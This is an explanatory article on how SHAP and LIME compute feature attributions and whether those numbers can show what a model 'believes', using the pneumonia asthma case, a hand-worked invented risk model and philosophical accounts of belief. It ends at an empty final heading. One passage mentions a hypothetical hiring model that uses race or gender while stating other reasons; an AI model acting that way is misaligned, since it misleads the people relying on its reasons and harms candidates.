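# Using SHAP and LIME to identify what an AI system believes

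## What SHAP and LIME measure, and what a model's belief could be

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A model here is a function fitted to data that takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a probability of death. Both methods give each part of the input, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to one output. This number is called a feature attribution, and it is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In a patient's record, the features are the columns of a table, such as age or heart rate. In a text they are usually words, and in a photograph they are regions.

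If an investigator sees a negative SHAP or LIME value for "asthma" and writes that the model believes asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying, they are claiming much more than the value supports. A medical project from the 1990s shows why people want to make such claims about belief and how much can depend on them.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The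 researchers also trained a rule-based system, which was less accurate but had rules people could read. It had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

The rule reflected a true pattern in the data, although it looked absurd because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) later added a second reason, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The explanation came from doctors' knowledge of hospital practice and could not have been found in the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode, reports that the doctors thought the matter over and said the pattern was "probably"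 real. One of the project's datasets, which Caruana and colleagues used again two decades later, has 46 features for each patient, including asthma but not intensive care, so the model used asthma as a proxy for the treatment.

The rule described past patients accurately, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low. The project rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could find its weight on asthma and change the sign.

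The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because they were trained on the same data as the rule-based system, but nobody had found the rule in the networks. The researchers worried even more about harmful patterns that no readable model had exposed. Their inference was reasonable, and Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again when they trained a newer type of readable model on the records of 9,847 patients from the project. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for similar reasons. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a reader can see what each feature contributed to a patient's score. SHAP and LIME are attempts to get comparable numbers from models without such readable parts.

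### An invented model with three features

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered inputs and record the output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the complex one near the original input, and its weights are the attributions. SHAP compares the input with a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs. It measures how the output changes when a feature takes its actual value instead of a baseline value, and averages that change over the combinations of other features that could already have their actual values.

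A model small enough to compute by hand makes it possible to check what such numbers do and do not reveal. The one below is an invention, with no patients behind it. It has three features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: O (the patient is over 65), L (the patient has low oxygen) and A (the patient has asthma). Its output is a risk of death:

Risk = 0.15 + 0.20·O + 0.30·L − 0.20·A·L

| Over 65 (O) | Low oxygen (L) | Risk without asthma (A = 0) | Risk with asthma (A = 1) |
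|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| yes | no | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| no | yes | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The patient whose output we want to explain has all three features, so the risk is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.45. Asthma has no term of its own in the formula. It changes the risk only for patients with low oxygen, lowering it by 0.20. These numbers could come from a hospital that rushes asthmatic patients to intensive care when their oxygen is low and otherwise treats them like everyone else.

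### Three meanings of "the model believes"

Philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006, revised 2023). The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. Saying that a model believes a proposition p can mean at least three things.

A model's "belief" can refer to a predictive belief, which is the model's output read as a belief about one case, such as that this patient has a 45% risk of dying. The term comes from Ma and Valton's *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023). Their examples include a 75% chance that a patient has some medical condition and a high likelihood that a borrower will default. They count such outputs among the most clearly belief-like states that AI systems have.

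A model's "belief" can also refer to a learned generalisation, a consistent pattern in the model's behaviour that someone interprets as a general belief, such as "asthma lowers risk". This can't be read from a single output because it concerns how outputs differ between patients.

In its most demanding sense, "belief" refers to a belief representation, an internal state that encodes a proposition as true and that the model uses in producing its outputs. The invented model gives a predictive belief for every patient and shows a clear pattern in how it handles asthma, yet it contains nothing that marks any proposition as true or false. The coefficient −0.20 fixes that pattern, but it doesn't encode a generalisation about asthma as true. It is a quantity in a sum, and the model has no mechanism for negating the generalisation, combining it with another claim or drawing a conclusion from it.

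Whether the weaker readings deserve the word "belief" at all depends on what beliefs are, and on that philosophers disagree.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Ma and Valton take a functionalist and dispositionalist view. Functionalism defines a mental state by what typically causes it and what it causes in turn, and dispositionalism defines belief by what the believer tends to do. They compare a belief to a hard drive, which counts as a hard drive because of what it does for the computer, whether it contains metal platters or memory chips. In their first attempt at a definition, believing a proposition means being disposed to reason and act in ways that make sense if the proposition is true. A credit-scoring system fits this description when a high estimated chance of default leads it to refuse a card. In a footnote, one of them remarks that machine-learning researchers often treat beliefs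 as probability distributions, but the other wonders whether that describes only the structure of a belief and leaves out what the belief is about.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related position in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025). He holds that readily observable facts settle whether something believes a proposition, and that its deep architecture matters only in so far as it supports those facts. On this account, belief resembles a personality trait. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in an extraverted way, whatever their brain is like. His argument is pragmatic. People care what others believe because they care what others will do, feel and infer. Suppose some people had all the usual dispositions but an unusual inner structure, and philosophers refused to call their states beliefs. Everyone would soon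 need a new word for what these people share with the rest of us, and that word would be more useful than "belief".

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions relevant to belief, so it is hard to attribute belief in the full sense to present machines. For practical purposes he proposes "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and the internal transitions that support it. A language model has the belief* that p if it consistently outputs p when asked, brings up p where relevant, rarely outputs the denial of p, and commonly outputs what follows from p. This pattern must also remain stable unless the model receives new evidence. In early 2025 he judged that language models did not generally qualify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes contradicted itself about which element is two places to the right of manganese. The models were more stable on common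 knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, and there they came close to qualifying.

A pneumonia model is stable, since it gives the same risk for the same record every time, but it does badly on nearly everything else in that list. Its only output is a number, and it cannot assert that asthma lowers risk or infer anything from that claim. Anyone who calls its pattern a belief on dispositional grounds is relying on a narrow set of dispositions.

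Daniel Dennett's intentional stance ties belief to prediction by an observer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an observer can predict behaviour from physical law, as with a diver's path through the air, or from design, as with the rise in a jogger's pulse on a hill. An observer who takes the intentional stance instead attributes beliefs and desires to a system and predicts that it will act rationally on them. For example, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains why someone boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. For Dennett, a system has a belief if its behaviour follows a pattern that such an attribution captures well and that is hard to capture from physical law or design. He accepts that a sophisticated chess program would have beliefs by this standard. The philosopher John Zerilli has applied the same stance to explanations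 of machine learning.

The invented risk model is probably too simple to pass Dennett's test. Anyone who knows the formula can predict every output exactly, so talk of belief adds nothing. A neural network with thousands of weights is a better candidate. Nobody can predict its outputs by reading the weights, and "it treats asthma as protective" may be the shortest accurate summary of part of its behaviour.

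Dennett also accepts that two incompatible sets of attributions may fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. The three-feature formula shows a mild version of this. Given the term −0.20·A·L, an investigator could write that asthma lowers the risk of patients with low oxygen, or that low oxygen is less dangerous for patients with asthma, because low oxygen adds 0.10 to their risk and 0.30 to everyone else's. The two statements agree for all eight possible patients, but they sound like different beliefs, and a doctor might look for different causes behind them.

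### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists think that accounts of this kind leave out the belief itself. They hold that someone believes p when a representation with the content p is in their mind and plays the right part in reasoning and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that stores an internal sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O" and retrieves it when someone asks what water is made of.

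Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, examine what this would require of a large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text. They look inside the model for evidence of belief, though they do not claim that belief always needs an inner representation. An investigator can learn what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it has preferences at all. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter all of its internal activity. They read that activity with probes, small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from it. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use probes to study belief-like representations. A successful probe is not enough to establish a belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria, each a matter of degree.

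Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, because if beliefs are worth attributing to the model, true ones should explain some of its success. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found beliefs, since other properties coincide with truth in any usable set of test sentences. In earlier work, the two philosophers re-examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

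Coherence requires that the attributed beliefs fit together. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change whether the model represents it as true. The same method of measurement must also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Properties other than truth can also meet this requirement, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

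Uniformity requires that the model represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that this criterion is partly for the investigator's convenience, and that some evidence already counts against it, because researchers have found that the internal direction corresponding to truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

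The use condition requires a representation to help determine the model's output in the way a belief would. One way to test this is to alter the representation. If an investigator flips the internal marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence the model was using the marker as a belief.

These criteria suit systems that handle sentences. A pneumonia network receives 46 values and returns one probability, so there is no natural way to ask whether it represents "asthma lowers risk" and its negation coherently. The use criterion is the easiest to apply here, because researchers can alter part of the network and see whether its predictions for asthmatic patients change. A change would show which part produces the pattern, but showing that the part encodes a proposition would take further argument.

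Researchers also disagree about whether a model's internals are the best place to look for its beliefs. Schwitzgebel objects in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalism commits too heavily to one picture of how minds are built. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding belief-like states inside a model are too fragile and need grounding in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which seems safer for a system as complicated as a language model.

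### Beliefs or belief-like states

A sceptic can accept that all the patterns exist and still deny that the system has beliefs. Ma and Valton take seriously the possibility that current systems lack the kind of agency a believer needs and so have only belief-like states. They suspect that their argument would lose little if this were true. Schwitzgebel says that AI systems that meet the behavioural standard are at best in-between cases of believers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that language models may contain nothing that satisfies their criteria, in which case they say that describing the models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

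For a risk model the sceptic has the stronger case. The model does not act on its output, has no other views for the output to fit or contradict, and cannot be surprised. "Belief-like" is the more accurate word, and an investigator loses almost nothing by using it, since the hospital's question was what would happen to asthmatic patients if doctors followed the predictions. The word "belief" is misleading when it suggests reasons that the model does not have. A person who believed that asthma lowers the risk of death would presumably have some idea why. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models rest on correlation, even where readers are tempted to interpret the curves causally, and the data behind the asthma rule contained no record of the treatment that explained it.

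### Which of these an attribution can bear on

A model's predictive belief is its output, such as 0.45, so an investigator can read it without an attribution. SHAP and LIME add an account of which features contributed to that output. This helps in judging whether the prediction has a sensible basis, but it does not change the prediction's content.

SHAP and LIME also cannot detect a belief representation, but for the opposite reason. When the features are parts of the input, the model affects both methods' results only through its outputs. Suppose someone replaces the three-feature formula with a list of its eight risks and a program that looks up the right one. The list has no term for asthma combined with low oxygen, and it does not contain the number −0.20. Yet SHAP would give exactly the same attributions for the formula and the list, and so would LIME, apart from the randomness in its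 perturbations. An attribution therefore cannot show what is happening inside the model. This is not a problem for dispositionalists, who hold that two systems with the same dispositions have the same beliefs. For representationalists, it means that attributions cannot identify beliefs and the investigator needs other tools. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, uses race or gender, and gives other reasons for its recommendations. Attributions might help to expose that influence, but they could not show that the model represents any proposition about race as true.

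That leaves learned generalisations, where attributions do count as evidence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) makes a well-supported claim of this kind about language models. Freedman and Toni had models choose between pairs of options, for example two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices, and its weights give every attribute a signed contribution to the choice, much as a LIME surrogate does. On new problems the regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging, that attribute was the main driver in under 2% of cases. They call the stable priorities they found "superficial belief", a weak kind of belief. The models' own reports were a poorer guide, as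 the attribute that a model named as most important matched the regression's main driver only 61% of the time.

The claim rests on a regularity across many decisions. Each regression drew on 4,800 responses, and Freedman and Toni tested it on held-out problems. A single SHAP or LIME explanation concerns one input. It also differs in form from the belief it is supposed to reveal, because a list of influential features does not include the condition that a rule has. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* (2025), for example, looks for "belief-driven heuristics" in language models, such as the rule that if a topic is controversial, the model should oversimplify it.

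In the invented model, asthma lowers risk only when oxygen is low. The negative attribution for asthma in the patient with a risk of 0.45 doesn't reveal this condition, because it is equally consistent with asthma lowering risk regardless of oxygen. If asthma did lower risk regardless of oxygen, a patient over 65 with asthma and normal oxygen would have a lower risk than a similar patient without asthma, but the model gives both patients a risk of 0.35.

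## How to compute a LIME explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. For the patient with a 45% risk, LIME gives asthma a negative attribution, but its size depends on settings the investigator chooses.

### From an input to a list of coefficients

The investigator first chooses features that people can understand, which may differ from the model's actual inputs. A text classifier, for example, often receives each word as a long vector of numbers. A score for one of those numbers would mean nothing to a reader, so LIME scores whole words. It represents each altered copy of the input as a list of ones and zeros, one for each feature. A 1 means the feature keeps its actual value ("on"), and a 0 means LIME has removed or replaced it ("off"). The original input is a list of all ones.

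LIME then generates perturbations by turning off random sets of features. It converts each perturbation back into a full input, such as a review with four words missing, and runs the model on it. With 5,000 perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

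Perturbations close to the original input get more weight, because the surrogate only has to be accurate near that input. Each perturbation's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a setting called the kernel width. The weight is 1 at the original input and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, more quickly when σ is small.

The last step is to fit the surrogate. LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

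Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum is over the perturbations. Each perturbation is written as z in the model's input format and as z′ in a list of ones and zeros. The squared difference between the model's output f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z′) measures the surrogate's error on that perturbation. Multiplying by the weight π(z) makes errors near the original input count more than errors far from it.

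Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Without it, the explanation of a review with 300 different words would have 300 coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any linear surrogate with more than K features, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, so they selected K features with a lasso, a type of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted ordinary least squares to those features.

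Each coefficient of g is the attribution for one feature and estimates how much the output changes when that feature goes from off to on. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a random forest that predicts heart disease. For one low-risk patient, LIME gave +0.19 to a flat ST slope (a measurement from the heart's electrical trace) and −0.13 to the absence of chest pain during exercise. The absence of a symptom can have a coefficient because "on" means the feature has the patient's own value.

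### Tables, text and images

For tables, the software package lime splits each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so the attribution belongs to a range, such as "age between 61 and 74". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that, to create a perturbation, the package picks a random bin in each column and then a value inside that bin. The feature is on if that bin contains the original value. For categorical columns, such as whether a patient has asthma, the package draws each value with a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. It samples each column independently, so a perturbation can combine a young adult's age with a medical history that only old people have.

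Text needs no bins because the words already serve as features. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the package first randomly picks how many distinct words to delete, then which ones. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so a "not" in the first sentence and a "not" in the last share one coefficient.

For images, the features are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the package randomly switches each superpixel on or off with equal probability and fills those that are off with their own average colour. The user usually sees the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. When Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, for example, LIME highlighted the fretboard.

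The replacement colour affects the result. A patch of plain wall looks almost the same after LIME fills it with the patch's average colour, so its coefficient can be close to zero even if the model relies on that patch. The presence or absence of patches cannot explain some predictions at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

### The three-feature model by hand

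The invented risk model has only eight possible inputs, so an investigator can use all of them rather than a random sample. The patient is over 65 (O) and has low oxygen (L) and asthma (A). Turning a feature off sets it to 0. D² is the number of features that are off. With σ² of about 0.72, each feature that is off multiplies an input's weight by 0.25.

| Features on | Number off | Model's risk | Weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weights in column 4 |
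|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, L, A | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.458 |
| O, L | 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.618 |
| O, A | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.318 |
| L, A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.258 |
| O | 2 | 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.40 | 0.478 |
| L | 2 | 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.40 | 0.418 |
| A | 2 | 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | 0.118 |
| none | 3 | 0.15 | 0.0156 | 0.20 | 0.278 |

If all eight rows count equally, the best linear surrogate is 0.20 + 0.20·O + 0.20·L − 0.10·A. Garreau and Mardaoui show that with a very wide kernel and coin-flip sampling, a feature's coefficient is twice the difference between the average output with that feature on and the overall average. The average risk is 0.30 with asthma on and 0.35 overall, so the asthma coefficient is 2 × (0.30 − 0.35) = −0.10, matching the surrogate above.

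With the weights in the table, the best surrogate becomes 0.278 + 0.20·O + 0.14·L − 0.16·A. The coefficient for age stays the same, and the coefficients for low oxygen and asthma each fall by 0.06.

The coefficients depend on the weights because asthma and low oxygen interact. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for asthma, so the fit averages asthma's effect at low oxygen (−0.20) and at normal oxygen (0). With equal weights, the average is −0.10. With the unequal weights, rows with low oxygen carry 80% of the total weight, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.16. Low oxygen's effects, +0.10 with asthma and +0.30 without it, average 0.20 with equal weights and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14 with the unequal ones. Age adds 0.20 in every row, so its coefficient is the same under any weighting.

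Each surrogate correctly solves its own fitting problem. The coefficient −0.10 is asthma's average effect over all eight kinds of patient, while −0.16 is its average effect over patients who mostly resemble this one. An investigator who reports either coefficient without the weighting leaves out information needed to interpret it.

The coefficients also lack completeness, the property that attributions sum to the output minus the average output on the baseline. If the baseline is the patient with all three features off, the difference in risk is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, but the coefficients +0.20, +0.14 and −0.16 sum to 0.18. (The equal-weight coefficients happen to sum to 0.30.) Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that without completeness, users have no simple way to check whether a LIME explanation has left something out.

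### Choosing the kernel width

A narrow kernel keeps the surrogate close to the patient. In the invented model, as σ shrinks towards zero, asthma's coefficient approaches −0.20, the exact effect of asthma on this patient's risk when nothing else changes. But when LIME has to sample, a narrow kernel leaves few perturbations with much weight, so the coefficients vary more from run to run, and the small ridge penalty that the package applies by default can pull them towards zero. A wide kernel gives steadier coefficients but mixes in patients who are quite unlike this one.

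The package's default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.30 for three columns. The package also halves the exponent, according to Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, so each feature that is off multiplies the weight by 0.74. If all eight combinations were equally likely, asthma would get −0.11 and low oxygen +0.19, close to the equal-weight answer. On a table with 46 columns, like the pneumonia data, the factor would be 0.98. At that width, a feature's coefficient is practically an average over the whole range of the data rather than the local estimate LIME is meant to give.

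The kernel's width can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose the interaction in the invented model were −0.40·A·L instead of −0.20·A·L. Low oxygen would then add 0.30 to the risk of patients without asthma and subtract 0.10 from the risk of patients with it. Equal weights would give low oxygen a coefficient of +0.10, and the narrower kernel would give −0.02. Two investigators using these different weightings on the same patient and model would therefore disagree about whether the model treats low oxygen as dangerous or slightly protective.

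This happens with real models too. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one document had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, close to the package's default of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width for text. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They computed LIME coefficients with the width set to the median distance between applicants, a common rule, and again with half that width. Halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. That 20% includes any coefficients so close to zero that their sign hardly matters, but it is still high for a setting that users often leave unchanged.

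Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tables because they found sign changes and vanishing coefficients at small ones. Large widths are sensible for a stable summary, but they describe an individual patient less closely, which is a drawback when the claim is about what drove that patient's prediction.

The weights don't have to depend on distance in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats LIME as a general method in which different weightings give different attributions. One weighting, with no complexity penalty, gives the Shapley values that SHAP is built on.

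### Choosing the samples, the bins and the number of features

The sampling scheme, like the kernel, affects the coefficients. Sampling each feature as on or off equally often covers every combination, including rare ones. The package instead draws categories at their training frequencies, which keeps each feature realistic on its own. But if only one patient in ten had low oxygen and one in ten had asthma, most perturbations would have normal oxygen, where asthma has no effect. Even with equal weights, asthma's coefficient would shrink from −0.10 to −0.02 and low oxygen's would rise to +0.28, although the model and the patient were the same. Amoukou and Brunel object more generally that LIME samples features as if they were independent, so the surrogate may describe how the model behaves on combinations that don't occur in real data.

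Bins make explanations easier to read, since a doctor learns more from "oxygen in the lowest quarter" than from a coefficient per percentage point. But binning also makes LIME give the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, for any two inputs that share all their bins, while a patient just across a boundary can get a very different one. Narrower bins reduce the problem, and users can also turn binning off in the package. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that changing how numerical features are represented changed LIME's attributions, while the surrogate's goodness of fit stayed almost constant.

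The cap on the number of features depends mostly on how many a reader can take in. By default, the package shows up to ten for tabular data. Padmanabhan and colleagues showed five and warned that a short list may exclude clinically relevant factors. A cap of two would cause this problem in the invented model. With equal weights, asthma has the smallest coefficient and drops out, so the explanation contains no trace of the pattern under investigation. With the narrower kernel, low oxygen has the smallest coefficient, so the reader would see age at +0.20 and asthma at −0.16 but not low oxygen, the one feature on which asthma's effect depends.

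### When LIME misses a feature, or adds one

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained simple classifiers of product reviews that relied on at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can identify a short list of influential words, but it is little evidence of how well LIME works on tables, where it has to divide numbers into bins.

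*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME, derives the explanation that a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data gives for a linear model. Each coefficient is proportional to how fast the output changes with that feature, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tried the model 10·x₁ − 10·x₂ with eight further features that the model did not use. At a kernel width of 1, LIME picked out only x₁ and x₂, but their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the model depends equally strongly on both. When the width was changed to 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ disappeared while the one for x₁ remained.

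Their later paper analysed the package's default version, which measures distance by counting bins. In that version, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model. For any model that adds up separate effects, each coefficient depends only on its own feature, so age's coefficient stays at +0.20 in the invented model. But the number of bins can still hide a feature's effect. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient reflects the difference between the feature's average value in the input's bin and its average across the other bins. With five bins and an input in the middle one, the two bins below balance the two above, and the difference is close to zero however strongly the model uses the feature. In an experiment with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

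Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a defect because a formatting choice should not remove a feature that matters. One could reply that a typical age neither raises nor lowers a patient's risk relative to the average, so zero is a fair contribution. Either way, an investigator can't take a coefficient near zero as evidence that the model ignores the feature.

Coefficients are even harder to interpret when the model isn't linear. The package reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A low R² is a reason to distrust the coefficients, but they can be unreliable even when R² is high. The two surrogates for the invented model have R² of 0.90 and 0.93, yet their estimates for asthma differ by more than half of the smaller one. It also helps to compare the surrogate's output with the model's for the input being explained. The equal-weight surrogate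 gives the patient a risk of 0.50, while the model gives 0.45. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calls this difference the anchoring gap and attributes LIME's apparent advantage in overall fit to it. In the extreme cases, LIME fitted nearby inputs well but badly misstated the prediction it was meant to explain. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-based one, because a linear formula may miss a model's nonlinear behavior.

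Amoukou and Brunel argue that an attribution method should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor is statistically related to a feature that does. LIME can break this rule when a model follows different formulas in different regions, because its perturbations cross from one region into another.

The invented model shows a local version of the problem. A patient over 65 with normal oxygen has a risk of 0.35 with or without asthma. If this patient has asthma, turning the oxygen feature off means giving them low oxygen, and in those perturbations asthma lowers the risk by 0.20. The low-oxygen perturbations carry 20% of the weight with the narrower kernel, so LIME gives asthma a coefficient of −0.04. With equal weights, the coefficient is −0.10. Both numbers summarise the neighbourhood correctly, but they are misleading as explanations of this patient's prediction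 because asthma makes no difference to it.

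## How to compute SHAP values

LIME's coefficient for asthma varied between −0.10 and −0.16 depending on how the investigator weighted the perturbations. SHAP takes its weighting from a theorem in game theory, so the investigator doesn't have to choose one, but they still have to choose a baseline. For the patient with a 45% risk, the baseline is a patient with none of the three features, whose risk is 15%. SHAP divides the difference of 30 percentage points among age, low oxygen and asthma.

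### Sharing a payoff among players

Cooperative game theory studies players who earn something together. Suppose we know what every possible coalition of players would earn. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the earnings of the full group. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the total changes when they join. Since that amount depends on who has already joined, the rule averages it over every possible order of joining. The result for player i is the Shapley value:

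φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are d players, and the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out player i. |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is what the coalition earns. The first bracket is the share of all d! orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the change in earnings when i joins S.

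Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this rule the basis of SHAP, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the use of Shapley values for single predictions to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The features are the players. A coalition is a set of features that keep their actual values, and v(S) is the model's output once something has replaced the rest. In the running example, a replaced feature becomes 0. With O for age over 65, L for low oxygen and A for asthma, there are six orders:

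| Order of adding features | Change from O | Change from L | Change from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, L, A | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| L, O, A | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| L, A, O | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| O, A, L | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| A, O, L | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| A, L, O | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

Every row sums to 0.30, and so do the averages. Asthma lowers the predicted risk by 0.20 if low oxygen has already been added and has no effect otherwise. Low oxygen comes before asthma in half of the orders, so asthma's average is −0.10.

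SHAP splits the interaction of −0.20 equally between asthma and low oxygen, so each gets −0.10. Low oxygen alone would add 0.30, so its SHAP value is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, acknowledge that attributions with one number per feature have to divide interactions between features in some such way.

You can't undo the division using only the three SHAP values. Another model, with the formula 0.15 + 0.20·O + 0.20·L − 0.10·A, gives this patient the same risk and the same SHAP values, but in that model asthma lowers everybody's risk.

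### Why this average and no other

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. Completeness, which LIME lacks, requires the values to sum to 0.30 in this example. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that make the same difference to every coalition. The null-player property requires a value of zero for a feature that never makes a difference. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

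The proof is short, and the invented model is already written in the form it uses. Any game splits, in exactly one way, into simple games that have a fixed value when certain features are all present and zero otherwise. The model splits into three simple games, with values of 0.20 when O is present, 0.30 when L is present, and −0.20 when L and A are both present. In each simple game, features outside the required set get zero because they are null players, and those inside it share the value equally, by symmetry and completeness. By additivity, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its shares, which is 0.20 for O, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 for L, and −0.10 for A.

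Each property rules out other ways of dividing the output. Without symmetry, one could use a single fixed order, and the order O, L, A would give asthma −0.20. Additivity is harder to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. The paper describes a rule that keeps the other properties but divides the total equally among all features that aren't null players. In our example, that rule would give asthma +0.10, although asthma never raises anyone's risk, which seems a good reason to want additivity. But the paper also shows that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for models that aren't additive. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the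 output, however extreme some of the values are.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem uses a different list of properties, which are completeness (which they call local accuracy), a form of the null-player property, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution must not fall. They argued that these properties made symmetry redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. For a product of three features, adding the features in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one and still has the three properties. The theorem holds once symmetry is added back, so the mistake doesn't affect the SHAP values.

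### What the theorem leaves to the user

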